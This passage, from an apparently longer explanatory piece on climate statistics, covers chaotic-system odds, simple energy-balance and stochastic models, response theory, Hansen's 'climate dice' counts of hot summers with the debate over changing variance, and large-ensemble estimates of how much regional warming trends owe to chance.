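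Daron and Stainforth tested how much this matters by letting *ρ* swing between 25 and 31. They ran 10,000 simulations and took the histogram after 40 time units, when *ρ* was back at 28. When *ρ* swung once every ten time units, or ten times per unit, the histogram looked much like the one for a constant 28. When it swung once per unit, about as often as the system circles a lobe, the histogram's shape changed far more than it does between a constant 25 and a constant 31.

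They then varied *ρ* irregularly and repeated the experiment with every rise turned into a fall. When *ρ* was 28 in both versions, the two histograms differed substantially, so the odds depended on how the forcing had changed as well as on its current value. A histogram built from ten time units of a single run, centred on the same moment, was different and misleading. Climatologists do much the same when they use 30 years of records to represent the climate at the midpoint.

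Someone who knew the equations and the whole path of *ρ* could still predict the odds. Ensembles started in the four regions all converged on the same changing histogram within about 20 time units. Daron and Stainforth warn that these results do not carry over to the real climate in any specific way. The distortion was also greatest when the forcing varied at the system's own frequency. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, which is very slow compared with the weather but not with the deep ocean.

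Vincze, Borcia and Harlander (2017), in *Temperature fluctuations in a changing climate*, tested the idea on real fluid. They used a ring-shaped tank of water 12 cm in radius, with a warm rim to represent the equator and a cold core to represent the pole. The tank turns once every three seconds, and eddies form in it that resemble the large weather systems of the middle latitudes. After 5,000 seconds of steady conditions, they switched off the cooling and recorded another 5,000 seconds as the "pole" warmed and the temperature contrast shrank. They kept nine runs in which the contrast had followed almost the same course.

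Single runs were misleading about variability. In one, the temperature fluctuated more before the change, and in another the fluctuations grew slightly afterwards. Neither difference was statistically significant. The spread between the nine runs increased from 0.35 to 0.38 °C. Vincze and colleagues call this increase significant, but nine runs give a standard deviation only to within about 25% at any instant, and each half of the experiment contains only about 25 eddy passages. By this rough estimate, chance could produce the increase. Their stronger evidence is that fluctuations on timescales longer than about 160 seconds grew in every run, by more than in 90 artificial series they built on the assumption that only the average had changed.

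Theory also implies that a weaker temperature contrast makes eddies smaller but slows their drift proportionally more, so they should take longer to pass a thermometer. In the tank, the average time between peaks and troughs did rise, from 199 to 215 seconds. Averaging the nine runs reduced the fluctuations to a third of their size, as expected for independent runs, since √9 = 3.

An average over histories can mislead. Kaszás, Haszpra and Herein (2019), in *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters*, used the Planet Simulator (PlaSim), a simplified climate model from the University of Hamburg. At today's level of sunlight, 1,367 watts per square metre, the model has two stable climates: one like the present, and one in which ice covers the planet and keeps it cold by reflecting sunlight. In Lorenz's terms, the model is intransitive.

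Kaszás and colleagues simulated a planet whose sunlight drops by 5.7% for 50 years and then returns to full strength. At the lower level only the frozen climate is stable, but the planet takes decades to freeze. They ran 125 simulations that differed only in small disturbances to the starting air pressure. The simulations stayed close together for about 90 years and then drew apart. When full sunlight returned, 85% went on to freeze and 15% recovered. The average temperature across all 125 lies between the frozen and recovered climates, where almost no simulation ends up, so a useful forecast would give the two outcomes and their probabilities.

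The dimming was extreme. After allowing for the Earth's shape and the sunlight it reflects, it removes about 14 watts per square metre. That is about three and a half times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, in the opposite direction. By comparison, the Sun's output has varied by about 0.2% over the past 400 years. PlaSim also has no moving ocean. The experiment shows that a fully deterministic climate model can split in this way, but it is not evidence that the Earth is about to.

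A more practical difficulty is that the snapshot attractor ignores what people know about the present. It includes every state the climate could have been in today, though observations rule out most of them. de Melo Viríssimo, Stainforth and Bröcker (2023), in *The Evolution of a Non-Autonomous Chaotic System under Non-Periodic Forcing*, measured how long the starting state affects a toy model with three equations for the atmosphere and two for the ocean. In ensembles of 1,001 runs, its influence disappeared after about 19 years in the atmosphere, 50 years in ocean temperature and 90 years in salinity. With changing forcing, the time for ocean temperature ranged from 14 to 34 years, depending on where in the attractor the ensemble began. If anything similar holds for the Earth, a forecast for 2050 made in 2026 still depends partly on today's ocean, and so mixes predictions of the first and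 second kinds, as Lorenz feared.

### Why the loading can be calculated

For the Earth's average temperature, the calculation of the new odds rests on the conservation of energy, and the simplest version is

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *F* − *λT* + noise.

*T* is how much warmer the Earth is than it was before the forcing. *F* is the forcing. *λ* is the extra heat the Earth loses to space, in watts per square metre, for each degree of warming. *C* is the heat needed to warm one square metre of the surface, with the water beneath it, by one degree. The noise stands for the weather.

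Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives *F* a value of about 3.9 watts per square metre, and a mid-range estimate of *λ* is 1.3. At first the Earth takes in 3.9 watts per square metre more than it gives out. This surplus falls to 2.6 after 1 °C of warming, 1.3 after 2 °C and zero after 3 °C. Warming therefore settles at *F*/*λ* = 3.9/1.3 = 3 °C.

*C* affects only how fast the Earth warms. For a layer of water 50 m deep, the gap between the present temperature and the final one shrinks by about 63% every five years, so the Earth would be 1.9 °C warmer after five years, 2.6 °C after ten and 2.9 °C after twenty. The real ocean is far deeper, which greatly slows the last part of the warming.

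In this equation, initial differences die away. Two Earths that begin 0.3 °C apart and have the same forcing and noise are 0.04 °C apart ten years later. In a weather model such a gap grows, because winds carry and stretch small differences. But winds can only move heat within the system. Over the long run the Earth loses heat by radiating it to space, and a warmer Earth radiates more. Annan and Connolley use a pot of boiling water as an analogy. Nobody can predict where the next bubble will rise, but the water will be 100 °C at sea level and about 90 °C at 2,500 m.

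The comparison makes climate science look slightly more certain than it is, because *λ*, unlike the boiling point, is not known precisely. It combines the effects of everything that changes the Earth's energy budget as it warms, including clouds, water vapour and ice. With *λ* = 1.0 the same forcing gives 3.9 °C, and with *λ* = 1.6 it gives 2.4 °C. Annan and Connolley report that in all climate models the eventual global warming is almost exactly proportional to the forcing, and that the uncertainty is in how steep the relationship is. In the equation, *λ* determines that steepness.

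*λ* also has to be positive. In the Planet Simulator runs that froze over, spreading ice reflected so much sunlight that each degree of cooling reduced the heat coming in by more than it reduced the heat going out. That amounts to a negative *λ*, and the cooling continues until the planet reaches another balance.

### Weather as the noise

Lorenz expected that the best climate models would one day contain random numbers. A year later, *Stochastic climate models* (Hasselmann, 1976) supplied the theory. Klaus Hasselmann, a German oceanographer who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, divided the climate system into a fast part and a slow part. The atmosphere changes over days, while the ocean surface, ice and vegetation take months, years or longer. Weather acts on the slow part as a series of brief, nearly independent kicks. Hasselmann compared this to Brownian motion, in which a large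 particle wanders because much smaller ones keep hitting it.

Suppose that each year's weather pushes the ocean's temperature up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and that nothing pulls it back. The pushes add up like the total of many dice rolls, so the typical departure grows with the square root of time and reaches 1 °C after a century. With the restoring term *λT* and the 50-metre layer, about 82% of each year's anomaly survives into the next, and the typical departure levels off at about 0.18 °C. Random weather can therefore produce slow ups and downs in a climate record without any change in forcing or any special mechanism.

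Hasselmann argued that a restoring term must exist by considering what would happen without one. He estimated that random weather alone would then change the ice sheets by as much as an ice age does, and within about a century. Since that doesn't happen, something must limit these changes. Earlier theorists had looked for feedbacks that amplify small changes, but he thought the harder question was which feedbacks damp them.

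The theory also limits predictions of the first kind. If an ocean starts one standard deviation warmer than usual, the best forecast is a gradual return to normal, but new kicks add uncertainty at the same rate as the old warmth fades. Hasselmann measures skill as the size of the predicted signal divided by the combined size of signal and error, and gives no credit for forecasting either no change or a complete return to normal. Skill peaks at 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.75), or 0.5, when half of the anomaly is left, which takes about three and a half years in the 50-metre ocean.

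This ceiling applies to a climate with constant forcing. Adding a forcing of 3.9 watts moves the whole distribution up by 3 °C without changing its width, and the kicks don't limit the forecast of that shift. The width stays fixed in the simple equation, but in Lorenz's system, and perhaps in the tank, forcing changed the spread as well. Hasselmann's method also relies on a clear gap between fast and slow timescales. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (Ghil and Lucarini, 2020) lists the lack of such a gap among the main obstacles to understanding the climate.

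### One experiment for many scenarios

Response theory extends this reasoning to a full climate model. It assumes that a small change in forcing produces a proportional change in the statistics. If so, one experiment is enough to predict the effect of that forcing however it changes over time. For example, carbon dioxide that rises by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and its forcing grows by roughly the same amount each year. The rise can be treated as 70 yearly steps, each a seventieth of a doubling. Each step produces a seventieth of the response to a sudden doubling, starting in the year of that step, and the forecast is the sum of these responses. In the simple equation with the 50-metre ocean, the sum after 70 years is 2.8 °C, and the last 0.2 °C of warming comes later.

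Lucarini, Ragone and Lunkeit (2016), in *Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory*, tested this with the Planet Simulator. They abruptly doubled its carbon dioxide in 200 runs and averaged the results. From the average they calculated the response to a brief pulse of forcing (the Green function), and used it to predict the response to carbon dioxide rising 1% a year. They then ran that scenario 200 times to check the prediction.

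The predicted global temperature almost always stayed within the range of the direct runs, though it was slightly low between years 40 and 60. Twenty of the original runs would have been nearly as good as 200. Global rainfall needed more runs because it is noisier.

The method was less accurate for regional changes. Twenty years into the scenario, its error at the edges of the sea ice was about as large as the warming itself, though its predictions there had improved greatly by year 60. Melting ice uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, so the response there isn't proportional to the forcing. The method's local rainfall predictions were too dry near the equator and in the middle latitudes and too wet in the subtropics. Lucarini and colleagues attribute this partly to rain belts shifting and widening as the world warms, which a method that assumes a proportional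 response can't reproduce.

According to *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science* (2026), the Green function doesn't depend on the scenario, but a different type of forcing, such as volcanic haze, needs its own function.

The assumption of proportional change is most likely to fail near a tipping point. In the energy equation, a fall in *λ* from 1.3 to 0.13 would increase the response to doubled carbon dioxide from 3 °C to 30 °C, which is too large for a linear formula to be reliable. *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* (2026) connects the same kind of divergence with tipping in far more complicated systems. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) adds that the amplification appears only in quantities tied to the slow process behind the tipping, and only if the forcing acts on that process. A record of an unconnected quantity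 might therefore give no warning.

The mathematics is also unfinished. Lucarini and colleagues have to assume that the climate behaves, for practical purposes, like an idealised class of chaotic systems whose statistics respond smoothly to disturbances. *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* describes a numerical example in which the theory works even though the background conditions vary strongly, but notes that there is still no complete proof for such systems.

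### Wrong models have statistics too

Lorenz's system has a stable histogram at *ρ* = 28 and an equally stable one at *ρ* = 26, with an average about two units lower. Someone who believed *ρ* was 26 when it was 28 could run a million histories and get a very precise but wrong answer. The theory explains how a chaotic system can have predictable statistics, but it can't show that a given model has the same statistics as the Earth.

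The Planet Simulator is an example. In the version that Lucarini and colleagues used, doubled carbon dioxide eventually produces 4.9 °C of warming, which they note is just outside the range that the IPCC then considered likely. This corresponds to a *λ* of 0.8 in the energy equation. Response theory reproduced that model's global behaviour well, and would have done the same for a model that warmed by 2 °C. Forecasts of regional odds have a similar weakness. Strommen points out that models often make weather regimes too short-lived, which could make their response to a forcing badly wrong even if the forcing were exactly right.

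Theory hasn't settled whether the Earth is transitive either. Lorenz warned against trusting very simple models on this question, because changing one uncertain constant can make a transitive model intransitive. The same difficulty affects the debate about whether the Atlantic circulation has a second stable state. Lorenz thought large models could probably give the answer if run for long enough, which wasn't possible in 1975. Even then, the answer would be about the model, and the Earth has produced only one history to compare it with. Ghil and Lucarini regard the difficulty of separating forced from internal changes in that history as a major obstacle to a general theory of climate.

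## Temperature records: counting hot and cold summers

One town has only one summer a year, so climate scientists pool the records of thousands of places to get more rolls of the die. James Hansen, then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, proposed a count of this kind in 1988 and predicted the result.

### The coloured die

Hansen took the 30 summers from 1951 to 1980 at each place and sorted them by temperature. He called the ten hottest "hot", the ten coolest "cold" and the ten in between "average", and represented them with a die that had two red sides for hot, two blue for cold and two white for average. If summer temperatures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the boundaries between the categories lie 0.43 standard deviations above and below the mean, because a third of the curve lies beyond each of those points. In a town where summers have a mean of 20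 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, any summer that averages more than 20.43 °C counts as hot.

In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, his June 1988 testimony to the US Senate, Hansen estimated that the chance of a hot summer in Washington, D.C., would rise from 33% to between 55% and 70% by the 1990s. *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) describes the climate model that produced these figures. The model's grid boxes measured 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, about 900 by 1,100 km at the equator, and its ocean currents always carried heat at the rate estimated for the climate of the time.

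The group ran the model for three possible paths of greenhouse gases. On the middle path, scenario B, four of the die's six sides would be red in the first decade of the twenty-first century. Greenhouse gases then rose much as scenario B had assumed, so the forecast could be checked directly.

Four red sides is an imprecise forecast, because any share of hot summers between 58% and 75% rounds to four sides out of six. If the bell curve keeps its width, that range corresponds to a warming of 0.64σ to 1.1σ. The forecast does exclude unchanged odds, which would leave two sides red. Washington alone could provide only weak evidence. Ten summers there should include about six hot ones if the chance is 62% and about three if it is still 33%, but either number can easily be off by one or two.

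### The count

Hansen, Sato and Ruedy (2012), in *Public Perception of Climate Change and the New Climate Dice*, checked this with measured temperatures, without a climate model. For each box of a global grid, they took each year's average June–August temperature, subtracted the box's 1951–1980 average and divided by the box's standard deviation (σ). A summer 1 °C warmer than average therefore counts as 2σ in a tropical place where σ is 0.5 °C, and as 1σ in a northern place where σ is 1 °C. They counted how many boxes fell into each 0.05σ interval, taking 11 years at a time.

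The histograms for the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s were close to a bell curve. In the decade to 2011, about 75% of summers over land were hot, equivalent to four and a half red sides on a six-sided die and slightly more than the model had forecast. The change was more striking for summers more than 3σ above the base-period average, which covered 0.1–0.2% of the globe in a typical year of that period and about 10% of the land by the late 2000s.

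In a letter the following year, Hansen, Sato and Ruedy (2013), in *Reply to Rhines and Huybers*, gave the shares for land in the Northern Hemisphere:

| Summers | Cold | Average | Hot | Part of "hot" beyond 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1980 | 33.5% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 0.1% |
| 1981–1991 | 22.7% | 29.2% | 48.1% | 2.2% |
| 1991–2001 | 17.3% | 22.2% | 60.5% | 5.3% |
| 2001–2011 | 8.2% | 15.6% | 76.2% | 9.6% |

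Some critics said that the choice of base period had hidden the American heat waves of the 1930s. Hansen, Sato and Ruedy (2012), in *Increasing Climate Extremes and the New Climate Dice*, repeated the count with a base period of 1931–1980. Including the 1930s makes σ larger, especially in the American Midwest, so fewer recent summers pass 3σ. With the new base period, the share for 2006–2011 was 10% instead of 12%, and the share for 1931–1936 was 0.4%. Much of the United States was between 2σ and 3σ above average in 1934 and 1936, but the 48 contiguous states cover only about 1.5% of the world's area.

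### A shifted bell curve

Suppose that every place warms by 1σ and that summers vary around the new average exactly as they did around the old one. The boundary for a hot summer was 0.43σ above the old average, so it is now 0.57σ below the new one, and 72% of a bell curve lies above that point. The boundary for a cold summer is now 1.43σ below the average, and only 8% lies beyond it. The 3σ mark is only 2σ away, so the share of summers beyond it rises from 0.13% to 2.3%. The same calculation for other shifts gives:

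| Warming | Cold | Hot | Beyond 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 33% | 0.13% |
| 0.5σ | 18% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 1σ | 8% | 72% | 2.3% |
| 1.5σ | 3% | 86% | 6.7% |
| 2σ | 0.8% | 94% | 16% |

A warming of 1σ roughly doubles the number of hot summers but multiplies the number beyond 3σ by 17. The distribution curve falls so steeply in its tail that a small shift causes a large proportional change there.

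The table also shows why the chance of a warm winter has risen less than the chance of a hot summer, although winters have warmed more. In the middle and high latitudes, σ is typically 2–4 °C in winter and about 1 °C in summer. A winter warming of 1.5 °C where σ is 3 °C is a shift of 0.5σ, which makes 53% of winters warm. A summer warming of 1 °C where σ is 1 °C makes 72% of summers hot.

Cliff Mass, a meteorologist at the University of Washington, objected to this way of counting in a comment on RealClimate. He wrote that a modest warming produces a big change in the percentage beyond a threshold, and that many places that passed 3σ would have come close to it anyway. The table shows that his first point is correct. On his second point, a summer that reaches 3σ after 1σ of warming would otherwise have reached 2σ. A 2σ summer is still very hot but much less unusual, and used to happen about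 once in 44 years.

Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, replied that damage often begins at a threshold or grows faster than the temperature. If the harm from a heat wave rises with the square of its anomaly, the last degree of a 7 °C heat wave causes about 26% of the harm, compared with a seventh if harm rose in proportion to the anomaly. Whether to describe the effect of warming in degrees or in odds therefore depends partly on what a reader wants to know.

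### Ten per cent instead of two

If the bell curve shifted by 1σ without widening, 2.3% of summers would be beyond 3σ, but Hansen and colleagues measured about 10%. A larger shift alone doesn't explain the difference. The curve would have to shift by 1.7σ to put 9.6% of summers beyond 3σ, and then 90% of summers would be hot and under 2% cold. In 2001–2011, 76% were hot and 8% were cold. No shift alone could make both extremes this common, so the combined curve must have become wider.

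The shares of cold and average summers are enough to calculate how much the bell curve widened. In 2001–2011, 8.2% of summers were below −0.43σ and 23.8% were below +0.43σ, where σ is the old standard deviation. On any bell curve, those percentages correspond to points 1.39 and 0.71 standard deviations below the average. The two points are 0.86σ apart, which equals 0.68 new standard deviations, so the new standard deviation is 0.86σ/0.68, or about 1.27σ. The new average is 1.33σ above the old one.

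Under this curve, 9.4% of summers fall beyond 3σ, close to the 9.6% that Hansen and colleagues counted, although the calculation didn't use that figure. With the same shift and the old width, the share would be 4.8%. So about half of the area of extreme heat comes from the shift alone, and the rest depends on the widening.

### Had summers become more variable?

Hansen and colleagues at first took the widening to mean that the climate itself was varying more. NASA's summary of the study linked the widening to the water cycle, arguing that warming makes dry, high-pressure spells hotter and brings heavier rain at other times and places. *Loaded (?) dice*, a July 2012 post on Judith Curry's blog, had already objected that the analysis confused the trend with the variance and left it unclear whether temperatures now differed more from year to year or from place to place.

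Rhines and Huybers (2013), in *Frequent summer temperature extremes reflect changes in the mean, not the variance*, put numbers on this objection. They worked with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Using the same data and method as Hansen and colleagues, they found that the pooled variance rose from 1 in 1951–1980, where the method fixes it, to 1.88 in 1981–2010. They then made three corrections:

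- They measured each place's recent summers from that place's own recent average. Places had warmed by different amounts, and the original method counted those differences as variance. The figure fell to 1.49.
- They removed each place's trend within the 30 years. Steady warming makes the early summers of a period cooler than its average and the late ones warmer, which looks like variability. The figure fell to 1.24.
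- They allowed for a 35% fall in the number of weather stations. An average of fewer thermometers is noisier, and they estimated that this had added 26% to the variance. Dividing 1.24 by 1.26 gives 0.98, which they could not distinguish from no change.

They added that the main finding of Hansen and colleagues, that recent extremes would have been very unlikely without warming, survived all of this.

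The third correction is the weakest, because it depends on an assumed size for the error in each grid box. In their reply, Hansen and colleagues tested the effect of lost stations directly by using only the 1,886 of 6,147 stations that had records in both periods. The share of summers beyond 3σ fell only from 9.6% to 9.3%. With this smaller set, the calculation above again gives a spread of 1.27, so the lost stations seem to explain little of the widening.

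Uncertainty in σ, which is estimated from 30 summers, probably also accounts for part of the remaining 1.24. Where those 30 summers happened to vary little, ordinary later summers look extreme. If summers varied independently and nothing changed between the two periods, this effect alone would give an average ratio of about 1.07.

Two months later, Hansen, Sato and Ruedy (2013) removed most of the disagreement in *Reply to Stone et al*, a letter answering different critics. They reported that the average local σ over northern land, after removing both the average warming and the trend within each period, was 0.71 °C in both 1951–1980 and 1981–2010. Their earlier study had found a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 °C, and half of that rise remained after they removed the trend. But that study's figure covered the whole globe, and the measurements over the oceans had changed from ships to satellites in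 between.

The two groups still measured recent summers against different averages. Hansen and colleagues kept 1951–1980 as the standard because people, crops and wildlife are adapted to something like that climate, and against it the number of extremes rises steeply. *The 2021 western North America heat wave among the most extreme events* finds that the number of regions worldwide with hot extremes beyond 1σ, 2σ or 3σ rises over time against a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, but stays about level against the climate of the preceding ten years.

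### Adding together places that warmed by different amounts

The combined curve can widen even if no place becomes more variable. Suppose half the land warms by 0.5σ and the other half by 2.1σ, while σ stays the same everywhere. Then 0.6% of summers pass the old 3σ mark in the first half of the land and 18.4% in the second, or 9.5% overall. If all the land had warmed by the average, 1.3σ, the share would be 4.5%.

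Cold summers are also more common than they would be with uniform warming, at 9.1% instead of 4.2%, because the slow-warming half still has many of them. Each half lies 0.8σ from the overall average, so the combined curve has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.8²), or 1.28. The 2001–2011 count implies almost exactly this much widening. Real differences between places are gradual, but if they are about this large, they can produce the whole effect.

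The odds of a hot summer can change most in the regions that have warmed least, because summer temperatures vary less from year to year in some regions than in others. The standard deviation (σ) of summer temperature is less than 0.5 °C at low latitudes and more than 1 °C at high ones, so a uniform warming of 0.8 °C would be a shift of more than 1.6σ in the tropics and less than 0.8σ in the far north.

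In their reply to Stone and colleagues, Hansen and colleagues wrote that they can say with high confidence that a summer above 3σ is a consequence of global warming, wherever it occurs. In the example, though, the odds of such a summer rise by a factor of almost 140 in the fast-warming half but only about five in the other. The hemispheric average overstates how much warming raises the odds in slow-warming places, so attributing a single heat wave to warming requires working out the local odds.

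### Where variability has changed

Later work looked at each place separately before combining the results. In *Seasonally Resolved Distributional Trends of North American Temperatures*, Rhines, McKinnon and colleagues (2017) used daily readings from 3,220 stations between 1979 and 2014. They fitted a separate trend to each percentile of temperature, which allowed for different rates of warming on the coldest, ordinary and hottest days. This method shows any change in the shape of the distribution directly, without assuming a bell curve.

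In summer, the hot and cold ends of the distribution warmed at about the same rate as the middle, so the distribution shifted without changing shape much. In winter, it narrowed. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrank by 0.71 °C per decade for daily highs and 0.85 °C for daily lows, mostly because the coldest days warmed about four times as fast as the median day. Rhines and colleagues consider this consistent with the Arctic's rapid winter warming, which makes the cold brought by north winds less extreme.

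Toronto shows a similar pattern. *Exponential Family Trend Filtering on Lattices* (2022) finds that temperatures there had a higher average and a smaller standard deviation in the 2000s than in the 1960s, so the city lost many of its colder days. Compared with a higher average alone, the smaller spread removes more of the dice's blue sides but also makes extreme warmth less common.

### The counts since 2012

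The die has become more heavily loaded. *The Climate Dice Are Loaded. Now, A New Frontier?* (Hansen, Sato and Ruedy, 2023) reports that 87.6% of summers on northern land were hot, equivalent to just over five red sides. More than 20% of summers were beyond 3σ, or more than one side of the die. If that share is taken as 20%, a bell curve that fits both figures has shifted about 1.9σ from the old average and has a spread of about 1.3σ. Compared with 2001–2011, roughly a decade earlier, the shift was about 0.6σ larger and the spread had hardly changed.

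Cool seasons still happen. June 2023 was the warmest June on record worldwide, but it was cool in the United States, and someone on Twitter cited this as proof that the predictions of warming had failed. Averaging over the whole globe removes most of this local variation. According to Climate Central (2026), June 2026 was the second-warmest June since records began in 1850, and the last June cooler than the twentieth-century average was in 1976.

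NASA's animation *Shifting Distribution of Land Temperature Anomalies, 1964-2025*, published in February 2026, shows the distribution of annual land temperatures in degrees, without dividing them by σ. By 2025 the peak of the curve was about 1.2 °C above the 1951–1980 average, and the curve was almost twice as wide and about two-thirds as high as in 1961. NASA attributes the widening to regions warming at different rates, as in the two-halves example. Mark SubbaRao, who made the animation, says there is now "a wider range of temperatures". This is true of the map as a whole, but doesn't imply that temperatures in any one town vary more from year to year than they used to.

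### From counts to forecasts and causes

In 2012, Hansen and colleagues expected that another 1 °C of global warming would make 3σ summers the norm, because about 0.5 °C had already moved the hot end of the curve by more than 1σ. They thought the additional 1 °C was likely within 50 years if emissions continued as usual. If the shift continues at 0.6σ per decade from its present 1.9σ, the average summer will reach the old 3σ mark in about two decades.

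The count of hot and cold summers does not guarantee that the shift will continue at that pace. A player who sees a die become more loaded every year can extrapolate the trend, but the trend may stop if the person filing the die stops. Hansen and colleagues expected the shift to continue for a physical reason that does not depend on the count, which is that the Earth absorbs more energy from the Sun than it radiates to space.

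The width of the curve is also harder to forecast than its position. In *Summertime Temperature Variability Increases With Local Warming in Midlatitude Regions*, Chan, Cobb and colleagues (2020) note that the variance of summer temperatures had not yet changed significantly, and compare projections from 23 climate models for the end of the century under very high emissions. On average, the models project more variable summer temperatures over midlatitude land, but they disagree so much that in most regions the range covering the middle half of their projections includes zero change.

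The pattern is clearest in Europe. In models where Europe warms by about 3 °C, the variance of monthly temperatures hardly changes, but above that it rises by about 0.40 °C² per further degree. With 6 °C of warming, it would rise from 2.5 to 3.6 °C². Chan and colleagues calculate that the average temperature of a summer month would then exceed 30 °C once in 132 summer months, compared with once in 539 if the variance stayed the same. One possible reason for the higher variance is that dry soil has little water left to evaporate, so the sun's heat goes into warming the air. If the models are right, unchanged variability up to now is weak evidence that variability would stay the same in a much warmer Europe.

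The count can't identify the cause of the warming either. Answering their critics in 2012, Hansen and colleagues wrote, "The movement of the distribution to the right is global warming." That is true almost by definition, because the count is the temperature record sorted into categories. It would be just as true if a brighter Sun or a slow change in the oceans had warmed the land. NASA's summary treats the cause separately and relies on the IPCC's work to attribute the warming to greenhouse gases. Hansen and colleagues likewise told Stone and colleagues that they had deliberately separated the odds of hot summers from the cause of the warming.

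The climate could also have shifted on its own, as Hasselmann's theory allows. The 1.2 °C shift in NASA's curve is almost seven times the typical departure of 0.18 °C in the simple 50-metre ocean, but the strength of the random pushes in that example was invented. To rule out chance, scientists need to know how far the real climate wanders over decades when the forcing is constant, and they can't learn that from 75 years of summers during which it was changing.

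## Repeated simulations: how much of a trend is chance

To measure how much of a trend is chance, modellers use a large ensemble, usually 16 to 100 runs of one model with the same forcing. The runs differ only in their starting states, sometimes by as little as rounding errors, so any difference in their warming trends comes from internal variability.

### Forty versions of the same half-century

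Deser, Knutti and colleagues (2012) used 40 runs of a model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In every run, carbon dioxide rose from about 380 parts per million in 2000 to about 570 in 2060. The oceans, land and sea ice began in the same state each time, but the atmosphere's starting state came from different days in December 1999 and January 2000. *Forced and Internal Components of Winter Air Temperature Trends over North America* (Deser, Terray and Phillips, 2016) analysed a later ensemble of 30 runs, whose starting air temperatures differed by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree.

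The average of the runs estimates the forced change, because averaging 40 independent runs shrinks the luck about sixfold. Subtracting the average from any one run then leaves that run's luck. The runs forget their starting weather within a few years, so after that they approximate the theorists' snapshot attractor. This is the warming they produced between 2005 and 2060, from the coolest run to the warmest:

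| Place | Winter (°C) | Summer (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Mazatlán, Mexico | 1.0 to 2.5 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Phoenix | 0.9 to 2.7 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Seattle | −0.1 to 4.1 | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| United States (48 contiguous states) | 0.8 to 3.4 | 1.3 to 3.4 |
| All land | 2.1 to 2.5 | 1.9 to 2.3 |

In 40 draws from a bell curve, the lowest and highest lie on average about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, so each range is roughly a 95% range. Over 55 years, chance barely affects the warming of the land as a whole, but it can leave Seattle's winters with anywhere from no warming to 4 °C.

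Averaging over a larger area doesn't always narrow the range. In winter, the range is wider for the United States than for Phoenix or Mazatlán, because the chance patterns are as big as the continent. When the United States warms more than expected, Canada, China and parts of the tropical Pacific tend to warm less, and those differences cancel only in the global average.

### Why some winters might hardly warm

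Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years*, separated the effect of chance from that of forcing in the same 40 runs. Forcing warmed United States winters by 2.1 °C between 2010 and 2060. Chance reduced the warming by 1.3 °C in the coolest run, to 0.8 °C, and increased it by 1.3 °C in the warmest, to 3.4 °C.

Most of these chance differences between runs came from the winds. In one run, air pressure over the North Pacific rose by about 6 hectopascals over the 50 years, which drew cold air from the north down into Canada. In another, the pressure fell by about as much and mild ocean air flowed into western Canada. One pressure pattern of this kind accounts for 59% of the variance between the runs' winter pressure trends. The Pacific Northwest warms by 3–4 °C in 50 years if the pattern shifts two standard deviations one way, but by less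 than 1 °C if it shifts as far the other way, with parts of Washington and Oregon cooling slightly.

Simulations of the atmosphere over an unchanging ocean also drift from decade to decade, so such drift does not require a slow cycle in the ocean.

The share of runs that warm gives the chance of warming. Deser and colleagues calculated it for the 40 runs and for 17 runs of a German model. Over 50 years, both models gave winters a better than 95% chance of warming almost everywhere in North America. Over 25 years, the chance was only 55–75% in the northwest and southeast of the continent, depending on the model. Without any forcing it would be 50%. Twenty-five years without winter warming in a northwestern town is therefore weak evidence against greenhouse warming, since the probability of this is 25–45% with greenhouse warming and 50% without it.

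The observed record looks like one more run of the model. Between 1963 and 2012, winters warmed by more than 4 °C in northwestern Canada and by less than 1 °C in the western United States. This pattern lies within the range of the 30 runs that Deser, Terray and Phillips examined for the same years, several of which had large areas of cooling. They estimate that chance changes in the winds produced about a third of the observed winter warming over North America. One run matched the observed map closely, while others had nearly the opposite pattern, with correlations ranging from −0.7 to +0.7. Since all 30 came from the same model, a poor match between one run and the observed map is little evidence against the model.

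### How many years a trend needs

Suppose a place warms at a steady rate *b* and its yearly temperatures scatter around that trend with standard deviation σ. The slope of a straight line fitted to *n* years will be wrong by about σ√(12/*n*³), its standard error. This is σ divided by the square root of the sum of the years' squared distances from the middle of the record. With five years, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 10, and the standard error is σ/√10. For *n* years the squares add up to (*n*³ − *n*)/12, which is almost *n*³/12 in a long record. Doubling the length of a record therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8.

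The trend exceeds twice its standard error when *b* > 2σ√(12/*n*³), which rearranges to *n*³ > 48σ²/*b*².

- **One place.** With σ = 1 °C and a warming of 0.3 °C per decade, or 0.03 °C per year, *n*³ must exceed 48/0.0009, or about 53,300. That takes about 38 years.
- **The globe.** With σ = 0.1 °C and 0.2 °C per decade, *n*³ must exceed 0.48/0.0004, or 1,200. That takes about 11 years.

The globe warms more slowly than this place, but its trend can be detected much sooner because averaging removes nine-tenths of the scatter. As with the loaded die, these figures give only an even chance of passing the test. For a 98% chance, the true trend must be four standard errors, which takes 60 years at this place and 17 for the globe.

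Both required times are longer when part of one year's anomaly carries over into the next. If half does, a record contains only a third as many independent years, so the standard error grows by a factor of √3 and the required time by the cube root of 3, or 1.44. The 38 years become 54 and the 11 become 15. A slightly fuller correction in *Quantifying the Role of Internal Climate Variability in Future Climate Trends* (Thompson, Barnes and colleagues, 2015) gives 56 and 17. By that standard, the slowdown of 1998–2012 was too short to establish much on its own.

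For single places on land, memory matters little. Thompson and colleagues found almost none from one year's October–March average to the next, either in the model or in observations. They also derived a rule of thumb that, without memory, the 95% margin of error on a 50-year change is about equal to σ. If σ for a place's winters is 2 °C, the margin on its 50-year warming is about 2 °C in either direction.

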